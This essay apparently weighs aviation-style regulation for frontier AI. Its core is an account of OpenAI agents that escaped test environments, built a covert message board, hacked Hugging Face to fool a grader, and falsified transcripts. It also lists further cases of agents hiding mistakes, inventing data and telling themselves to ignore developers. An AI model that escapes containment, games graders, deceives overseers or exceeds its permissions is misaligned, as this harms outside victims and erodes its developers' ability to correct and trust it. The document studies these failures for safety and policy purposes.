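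Developers can reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed surroundings to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers study a range of representative uses in detail and borrow the nuclear practice of designing for the worst credible events, such as the largest tsunami that could plausibly hit the site. They admit that listing such events may be hard for AI. The reply is also much weaker for a model in training or internal deployment, where the developer owns the servers, employs the users and sets the permissions. OpenAI's guidelines go further than the 2024 frameworks by requiring safeguards outside the model, but the monitors they specify catch known kinds of misbehaviour, so developers still need to search for unknown kinds.

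The analysis would also have to be fast. A reactor built in the 1980s is still largely the same machine, while an AI developer may change a model, its tools and its permissions within a few weeks. Any of those changes can invalidate part of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby want software to link each claim to its evidence, so that engineers can see what a change affects. Mylius expects language models to take over some of the hazard analysis, although other researchers have warned that AI-written safety arguments should be treated as experimental until they are shown to be valid. If a company used its newest model to write that model's own safety case, it would lose the independence that the method depends on.

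## Have AI developers understood one model's failures before building the next?

AI developers have mostly built the next model before understanding the last one's failures. In the best-documented case, some OpenAI staff saw agents getting around their restrictions in late May 2026. The company kept training and testing its models, and in July the models broke into another company's servers. OpenAI then investigated far more seriously, paused training twice, and traced part of the behaviour to its own training methods. But it has relied more on containing its next models than on showing that the cause is gone.

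### What it takes to understand a failure

After an aircraft crash, investigators can look for a broken part. A model's failure leaves only its weights and a record of what it did. Investigators who understood such a failure would be able to:

- reproduce it, by putting the model into a safe copy of the situation and measuring how often it fails;
- trace it to training, by identifying the data, tasks or graders that produced the behaviour;
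- predict where else it will appear, in the same model or in others that share its training;
- fix the cause, and show this by testing the repaired model in situations that nobody used to design the fix.

Prediction is the hardest of these to fake. A wrong explanation can fit the failure that inspired it, but it will rarely predict the next one. Developers are much more easily fooled by a fix. If they train a model not to break out of one test environment, it may only learn to recognise that environment.

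*If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action does not prove that a model is knowingly acting against its developer. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found a more innocent explanation. Innocent explanations can also be wrong, and Anthropic had to withdraw one such explanation, its first account of its models' break-ins.

The testing organisation METR has made the most detailed proposal for such investigations. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others faked results or tried to hide what they had done. The newsletter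 secureainow notes in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that such agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees.

METR published a proposal for investigating AI incidents on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions, and whether they deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

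For such investigations, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. For the most thorough ones, it also suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

An ablation, in which investigators retrain a model without the suspected cause of a failure, is AI's closest equivalent to the water-tank test of the Comet. Suppose investigators suspect that a set of impossible tasks taught a model to break rules. They train a second copy from the same starting point without those tasks, then give each copy the same test 1,000 times. If the original breaks the rules 40 times and the new copy only 5 times, the difference is very unlikely to be chance variation in the test, so the tasks probably contributed. The five remaining failures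 would suggest another cause as well. Two training runs can also differ by accident, so careful investigators would train several copies.

Repeating a whole frontier training run would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to repeat only the last part, or use a smaller model and hope that the result also held for the larger one. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a company that does not wait may have released another model by then.

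### Bing and GPT-4o

Two earlier failures show how little explanation developers used to consider necessary. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened users, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. A tester in India had complained of similar hostility the previous November. Microsoft blamed long conversations, limited them to five questions, and began relaxing the limit within days. It did not publicly explain how training had produced the behaviour. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March behaved much better, but outsiders could not tell why.

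OpenAI did better in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The following week it explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had released it anyway because the measured results looked good. The company promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, and it measured flattery before releasing GPT-5 that August. This comes close to meeting the norm, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

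The GPT-4o update was easy to undo because the company still had the previous version and the harm came from conversations. Neither was true of the July 2026 failure.

### The warnings in May and June

The first sign of trouble came during training on May 8, 2026, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files. OpenAI had cut the agent off from the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. On May 12, an agent in another training run used Artifactory to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found notes and added their own, creating a message board among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

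By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but training continued.

On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and its message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test ran until July 4, when the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. On July 5, OpenAI's security staff found evidence of the takeover, shut the service off and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the route the agents had used, and testing resumed on July 7.

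The staff who handled the July 5 breach treated it as a weakness in Artifactory and fixed that weakness without finding out why agents kept looking for one. Within about a day of the restart, the agents had found another. As before the Three Mile Island accident, some people in the company had seen the danger, but those who decided to restart did not understand it. The June 27 decision also looks like normalization of deviance, because staff knew agents were misusing the service and let them continue.

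OpenAI probably strengthened the fault during the weeks when it could have been investigating it. The model that later led the attack was in training while the message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI found that this training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas in the technical report it says they "could have".

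### The attack on Hugging Face

The July test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. An agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a code that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with fewer safeguards than customers get. Others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in teams.

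Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. But they wrongly concluded that the automated grader would also check how they had got the codes, so they set out to deceive it.

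About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. On July 10 an agent found and shared working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, though Modal said its own platform was not breached.

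All this effort was pointless even by the agents' own standards, because OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained the codes.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical before joining in. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Platformer reports that a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a person.

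Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone at OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, but only because they had by then attacked OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI connected the two attacks on July 20, nine days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and told the public on July 21.

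Hugging Face might have made the connection without help, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. It had also already contacted the FBI.

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They arrived on July 29, the day after METR published its proposal, and received much less access than it had asked for.

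| | NTSB crash investigation | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | The board sets it | OpenAI set it, leaving out the earlier incidents in training, its own response and its planned remedies |
| Evidence | The board can demand records and testimony and examine the wreckage | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, with no access to the main model |
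| Time | Usually a year or more | Six days on site |
| Analysis | Government specialists, with help from the manufacturer's engineers | Three researchers, relying heavily on an AI model involved in the attack |
| Publication | The board decides what to conclude and publish | OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public |
| Money | Public funds | No fee, but free use of AI models worth about $400,000 |

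The restricted scope mattered most. The three could describe what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had made them behave that way, which is the main question in METR's proposal. They also did not have the research model, so they could not put it back into the same situation to see what it did. An NTSB inquiry with the same limits would examine the last minutes of a flight but not the factory or the airline's maintenance records.

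The evidence was less reliable than a flight recorder. Agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked contained false entries, all small. There were more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the reading. Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". A model involved in the attack might also overlook the same things when it analyses the attack.

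The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings. NTSB investigators do not have this worry, because an airline cannot refuse to let them in.

In OpenAI's favour, the visit was planned for two days, but the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they said they needed it. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but they say they know of no important redaction that their report does not mention. They also finished about six weeks after the attack, when the lessons could still affect models in training. The NTSB depends on manufacturers' engineers too, so OpenAI's involvement was not a fault in itself, but OpenAI, unlike those manufacturers, was in charge.

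The inquiry was still useful. OpenAI lists looking up solutions online as a main driver of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how to fool the grader. A developer who accepted only OpenAI's explanation might hide the answers better without correcting the agents' habit of deceiving graders.

Two experts pointed out in Common Dreams that everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

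### What OpenAI found

OpenAI blamed four kinds of behaviour: agents cheated for higher scores (known as reward hacking), persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The company searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication became more common as the run went on. It believes the communication began when agents applied what they had learned in teamwork training to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

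This explanation is plausible and much more than Microsoft offered in 2023, but it rests mostly on a correlation. Many things change over a training run, and OpenAI wrote only that reinforcing the cheating "may have contributed" to the later attack. Retraining the model without the impossible tasks or without the teamwork training would provide much stronger evidence.

OpenAI did reproduce part of the failure. It built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI relies on results like this for its main defence, which is that it had deliberately removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that customers never used the models in that form. This defence is reasonable as far as customers are concerned, but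 Hugging Face needed protection from the test itself.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company already had such monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests. It has since improved its monitoring methods with this incident in mind, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different one.

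Some critics think the focus on the models' behaviour is a mistake. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of machines going rogue distracts from the real problem. Many security experts have said basic precautions would have stopped many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

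Chen's answer seems right. Better security would probably have protected Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have put it in place in July without understanding its models any better. But security alone would leave OpenAI with agents that look for a way out whenever they get stuck, and each new generation is better at finding one.

### What happened to the next models

OpenAI moved quickly to stop all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It had done so by July 25, except for one version it had overlooked, which it shut down on July 29.

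The position of Astra, the next commercial model, was less clear. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and slowed its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's later technical report, another model from Astra's family had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 the model found material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training differed from Astra's, but a fault shared within the family was still a real possibility.

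On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused longer, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

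The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. This resembles the way test pilots expand an aircraft's flight envelope, and it is probably the closest any AI company has come to holding back a successor because of an earlier model's failure. The run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting it but did not say how much.

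On September 20 an agent escaped again while training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the agent could not reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

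This closely resembled the escape in May, but OpenAI reacted differently. It stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models while it closed the gap and attacked its own defences to look for others. The pause lasted until October 1. Writing down the safety case probably helped, because staff could see which assumption had failed.

On October 23, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet at all during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). In November, the company reported that it could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

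New models followed soon after the pause. Chandra and colleagues published test results for GPT-6 Astra in October, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Disclosure and the six further cases

The public learned of another failure from outsiders. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

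OpenAI published the rules on September 16, along with six more cases. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can now refer a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer.

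In the six cases:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
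- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public file-sharing sites without asking the user.
- Agents used Artifactory to exchange requests and answers between separate training tasks.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites so that others could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

These cases make it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was a freak event. Agents concealed things, looked for credentials or crossed boundaries in several settings, as one would expect if training had taught them a general habit. The earliest case dates from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard of it. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed what had happened during the model's training.

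The new rules are an improvement because they favour publication even when nobody is sure how much an incident matters, and they let staff who want to disclose a case appeal to senior leaders if a manager overrules them. But OpenAI decides which category a case belongs to, and the most serious cases are likely to be complex ones, which have no fixed deadline. OpenAI's staff also have to report to their employer, whereas pilots can report to NASA.

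### How far OpenAI met the norm

OpenAI failed to remove or contain the danger in May and June, when training continued while people inside the company knew that agents were escaping. It failed again on July 7, when it restarted the tests after closing only one of the routes agents could use.

Even then, OpenAI was capable of handling failures better. After the long-running model escaped to post its results, the company paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and only then restored limited access. That model was easy to catch, though, because it published what it had done. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, that models may also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out.

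From late July, OpenAI mostly did what an aircraft manufacturer would do with a suspect design. It withdrew the model, looked for causes, delayed the successor and told the public. It can now reproduce part of the failure and has a reasonable theory of how training produced it. But it did not foresee the September escape, so it probably did not fully understand the problem. In late August it was still developing much of the training meant to remove the cause, such as teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible. Chen said in September that he did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

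Anthropic has a similar problem, since its newer models still often did serious harm in its simulation of Mythos 5's attack.

Limiting the harm can be enough, as it was with the Boeing 787's batteries, but nobody knows the worst that the next model could do. The best available test is to attack the defences and see which ones fail. In October, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

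## Is it too early or too costly to regulate AI like aircraft?

OpenAI chose to pause its own training in 2026. A regulator that could order a pause, or keep a model off the market, would delay companies against their will, which many people think would be a mistake. Their objections are very strong against copying aircraft certification in full, since it takes years for each new design. They are weaker against a review that takes weeks, and weakest against requiring developers to deal with a known failure before they train the next model.

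### Aviation's late start

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, but the federal government could not certify aircraft until Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. For more than 22 years, an American could build an airplane and sell rides in it without federal approval. Many of these airplanes killed people, but builders tried a huge range of designs. By 1926, engineers broadly agreed on how to calculate whether a wing was strong enough, so the first federal inspectors had calculations they could check.

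One objection to regulating AI now is that a standard records what engineers have already learned, so a government that writes one too early will record guesses. The steamboat law of 1838, which gave inspectors no criteria and was ineffective, supports this objection.

But the United States was late to regulate aircraft even by the standards of the time, since Britain began certifying them in 1919. American manufacturers pressed for the 1926 law because they thought the public would be too frightened to fly without it. Regulators also began certifying aircraft without complete knowledge. They had been approving aircraft for decades before they learned from the Comet crashes how quickly a pressurised cabin could crack.

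The number of people exposed to a technology is also a better guide to when to regulate it than the number of years it has existed. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, whereas ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its launch.

Amodei agrees that 2023 and 2024 were too early for detailed AI regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that such a law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He thinks the evidence changed in 2026, especially when Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a model could be to computer security. He now wants rules modelled on the FAA's. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated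 research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

Some of these four dangers are better understood than others. Testers can see directly whether a model can break into a practice computer, but they have no comparable test of whether it would escape its developer's control. The objection that it is too early to regulate is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks than for loss of control. But *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, points out that waiting for better tests is also risky.

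### Learning from public use

OpenAI has long argued that developers learn things from releasing a model that they could not learn in a laboratory. It calls this approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* set out the case in 2025. The company had once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly, so in 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. By 2025 it expected AI to improve gradually. It argued that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because each system could teach developers how to make the next one safe and society would have time to adapt.

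The scale of deployment supports the argument, because a failure too rare to appear in laboratory tests can happen many times a day in a popular service. If someone notices the failure, the developer can study it.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, objected to where the statement put the burden of proof. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025), he thought it pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that a design is safe before it enters service. The history of GPT-2 also supports OpenAI's argument less than the company suggested. OpenAI released the model in four steps during 2019, each with a larger version, which shows that a developer can be cautious and still learn from use.

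OpenAI allowed for exceptions in its own statement. It said it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had helped develop. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which matters a great deal if the next model is much more capable.

OpenAI wrote in July 2026, after its long-running model had escaped from a test environment, that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But that experience came from limited, monitored use by the company's own staff before the public had access, much as test pilots learn about an aircraft.

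By September OpenAI was asking for compulsory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". He also said that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more of OpenAI's staff could use it. The company still believes in learning from use, but it no longer treats this as a reason to go without a required test before wider use.

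The argument for iterative deployment supports continuing to test after approval, as happens with drugs, but it gives little reason to make the public the first users. It also depends on developers taking the time to learn from one model before they release another, but in July 2026 OpenAI restarted its tests two days after shutting off the service its agents had broken into.

### Resilience and rules for uses

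Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should focus on how people use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to spread through the economy. They expect businesses to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early and do little damage.

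They oppose licences for building or distributing powerful models, mainly because they doubt that licences would work. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling. If licensing left only a few models on the market, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, including the belief that catastrophically misaligned AI is a danger.

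Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict in detail. Governments would collect reports of AI failures, protect whistleblowers, and help hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI. These measures are sensible however AI develops, and they would still work if somebody stole or published a dangerous model.

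However, their best example of light regulation depends on companies needing approval before deployment. They note that Waymo, the most careful of four driverless-car companies, was also the most successful, while its rival Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. They also list early aviation among the industries in which competition eroded safety until regulation stopped the erosion. They disagree with Amodei partly about what should need approval. Amodei wants strict tests for models but faster approval for products that AI helps to discover, such as drugs. A Lawfare article points out that aviation has rules for both the technology and its use, because the FAA approves aircraft and also regulates who may fly them and how airlines maintain them.

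Rules on how AI is used would also have failed to cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Nobody had put them to any use that a hospital or banking regulator would supervise.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, to answer the journalist Derek Thompson. He had argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers can't predict, and could justify banning the sale of some models. They replied that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

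By this standard, a ban on publishing a model that criminals might misuse is drastic. A law requiring developers to contain their models during training is much less so, because OpenAI's own agents had already attacked another company by July without any outside criminal being involved, and Congress could pass the law in the ordinary way. Narayanan and Kapoor also put voluntary evaluations before release near the mild end of their scale, since these could give defenders a few months to prepare.

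### What would the regulator measure?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, identified several practical difficulties in applying approval regulation to frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results.

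A drug's maker tests a particular molecule at a stated dose for a stated disease, but an AI model has no such obvious boundary. The regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the weights, the weights together with their instructions and tools, or every version that a customer retrains. It would also lack a clear outcome to measure, such as a patient's recovery or death, because nobody can list all the harms in advance, let alone estimate their probabilities. A model can harm people who have never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms the person who takes it. Different companies may train, adapt and sell the same system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for approval.

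*Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval for frontier AI, largely accepts that the foundations for it are missing. It proposes three urgent steps and four more that a government should pursue before applying approval to frontier models. It also notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices show that approval can work for AI with a fixed purpose, but not that it can work for a model that people can use for almost anything.

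Amodei's four dangers are one way to narrow the question. The regulator would only have to decide whether a model was too dangerous in those four respects, not whether it was safe in general. This would leave out many harms, including bad medical advice and fraud, which other agencies could handle.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to set measurement standards and make companies fix what the testers find.

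The US government has intervened in these decisions even without a formal system. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (May 2026) described the administration's handling of Anthropic's Mythos as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". In June, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Published criteria, even crude ones, would at least let companies know what they had to show and challenge decisions they thought were unfair.

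### Competition with China

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, expects an approval agency to slow American companies while Chinese rivals catch up. In August 2026 he called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him warning that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

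The American lead is short enough to make delay a serious concern. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of text models and cost roughly 40 percent less. If Chinese developers are three months behind, a review as long as a type certification would put them well ahead.

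A short review would do much less damage. If every American model waited one month, the lead would shrink from three months to two and stay there, because each later model would also arrive one month late. The delay would grow only if a queue formed. If the regulator could review 12 models a year and companies submitted 18, six would be waiting after the first year, and the last of them would wait half a year. The number of reviewers would therefore matter as much as the strictness of the tests, as the FDA found when it used companies' fees to hire more reviewers. The definition of a new model would also matter, since developers change their models all the time.

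Developers could also keep using a model internally during the review, including for research on its successor. This would protect their lead but leave the public exposed to the kind of accident that happened at OpenAI.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Labels do not prevent accidents, so a stronger reply is that since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public. The assessors pay close attention to political content, so this is not an aviation-style safety test, but the requirement shows that Chinese companies can compete despite needing approval.

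In September, Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Amodei suggested that the companies would need a waiver from antitrust law to coordinate it. Sacks answered that they were free to slow down without one. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already gave them enough reason to be careful. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he would still accept limited standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

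Sacks has a point about responsibility, since any company can delay its own model without asking anyone. His advice is harder to follow when companies need to act together. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for companies to agree not to. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They say a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

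The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against even discussing a joint pause. A law requiring every frontier developer to run the same tests would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Liability cannot fully replace such a law, because it applies only after the damage is done.

### Protecting the companies at the top

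Sacks also suspects that Anthropic wants rules that only a company like Anthropic could afford to follow. Others in the administration share the suspicion and called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has objected more broadly to keeping superintelligence "restricted to a few institutions", quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*.

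The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic has favoured rules that exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Lehane likewise wants the requirements to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he admits that large chains find it easier to comply.

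A threshold would protect start-ups that stay small, but a challenger would face the full requirements just as it became good enough to compete with the leaders. The fee would hardly matter to a company that could afford a frontier training run, but the wait might. During a three-month review, an established company could keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer would have to pay its staff and computing bills with nothing to sell.

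A regulator would probably demand stronger evidence from companies that publish their models' weights than from companies that only host their models, because nobody can take back published weights. That would be reasonable, but open models are among the main sources of competition for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Who writes the tests matters too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test models before deployment, which would let today's leaders design the tests their future rivals must pass. A public agency could also fall under their influence, as the FAA showed when it delegated work to Boeing's employees. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each review, funding reviewers through fees that rise with a company's revenue, and barring people with a stake in any AI company from judging another's model.

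### What a month's delay is worth

A simple calculation compares the cost of a delay with what it might prevent. Let *B* be the benefit that society loses for each month without the new model, and *t* the length of the delay in months. Let *r* be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of a serious accident, and *L* the loss that the accident would cause. The delay is worthwhile if

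*r* × *L* > *B* × *t*

*B* includes only the improvement over models that people already have. Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is $3 billion a month, the review takes one month, and the accident would cost $500 billion. The break-even value of *r* is then 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percentage points.

That reduction depends on how likely the accident was to begin with and on how much of the risk the review removes. This table uses the same invented figures.

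| Chance of the accident without a review | Share of the risk the review removes | Expected loss avoided | Worth a $3 billion delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $25 billion | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | $2.5 billion | No |
| 1% | 80% | $4 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | $2.5 billion | No |
| 0.1% | 100% | $0.5 billion | No |

A month of testing is worth the delay only if the model has a meaningful chance of causing harm and the tests can reduce that chance. The answer usually depends most on the reduction in risk, because it is by far the hardest input to estimate. Economists might disagree about *B* by a factor of two or three, which would move the break-even point by the same factor, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by factors of ten or more.

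Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such calculations should not guide policy. Insurers can price car accidents from millions of past crashes, but there is no similar record for AI, and nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction would prevent. This is a good reason not to use the table to set the length of a review. But those who refuse any delay still have to assume that *r* is below the break-even point.

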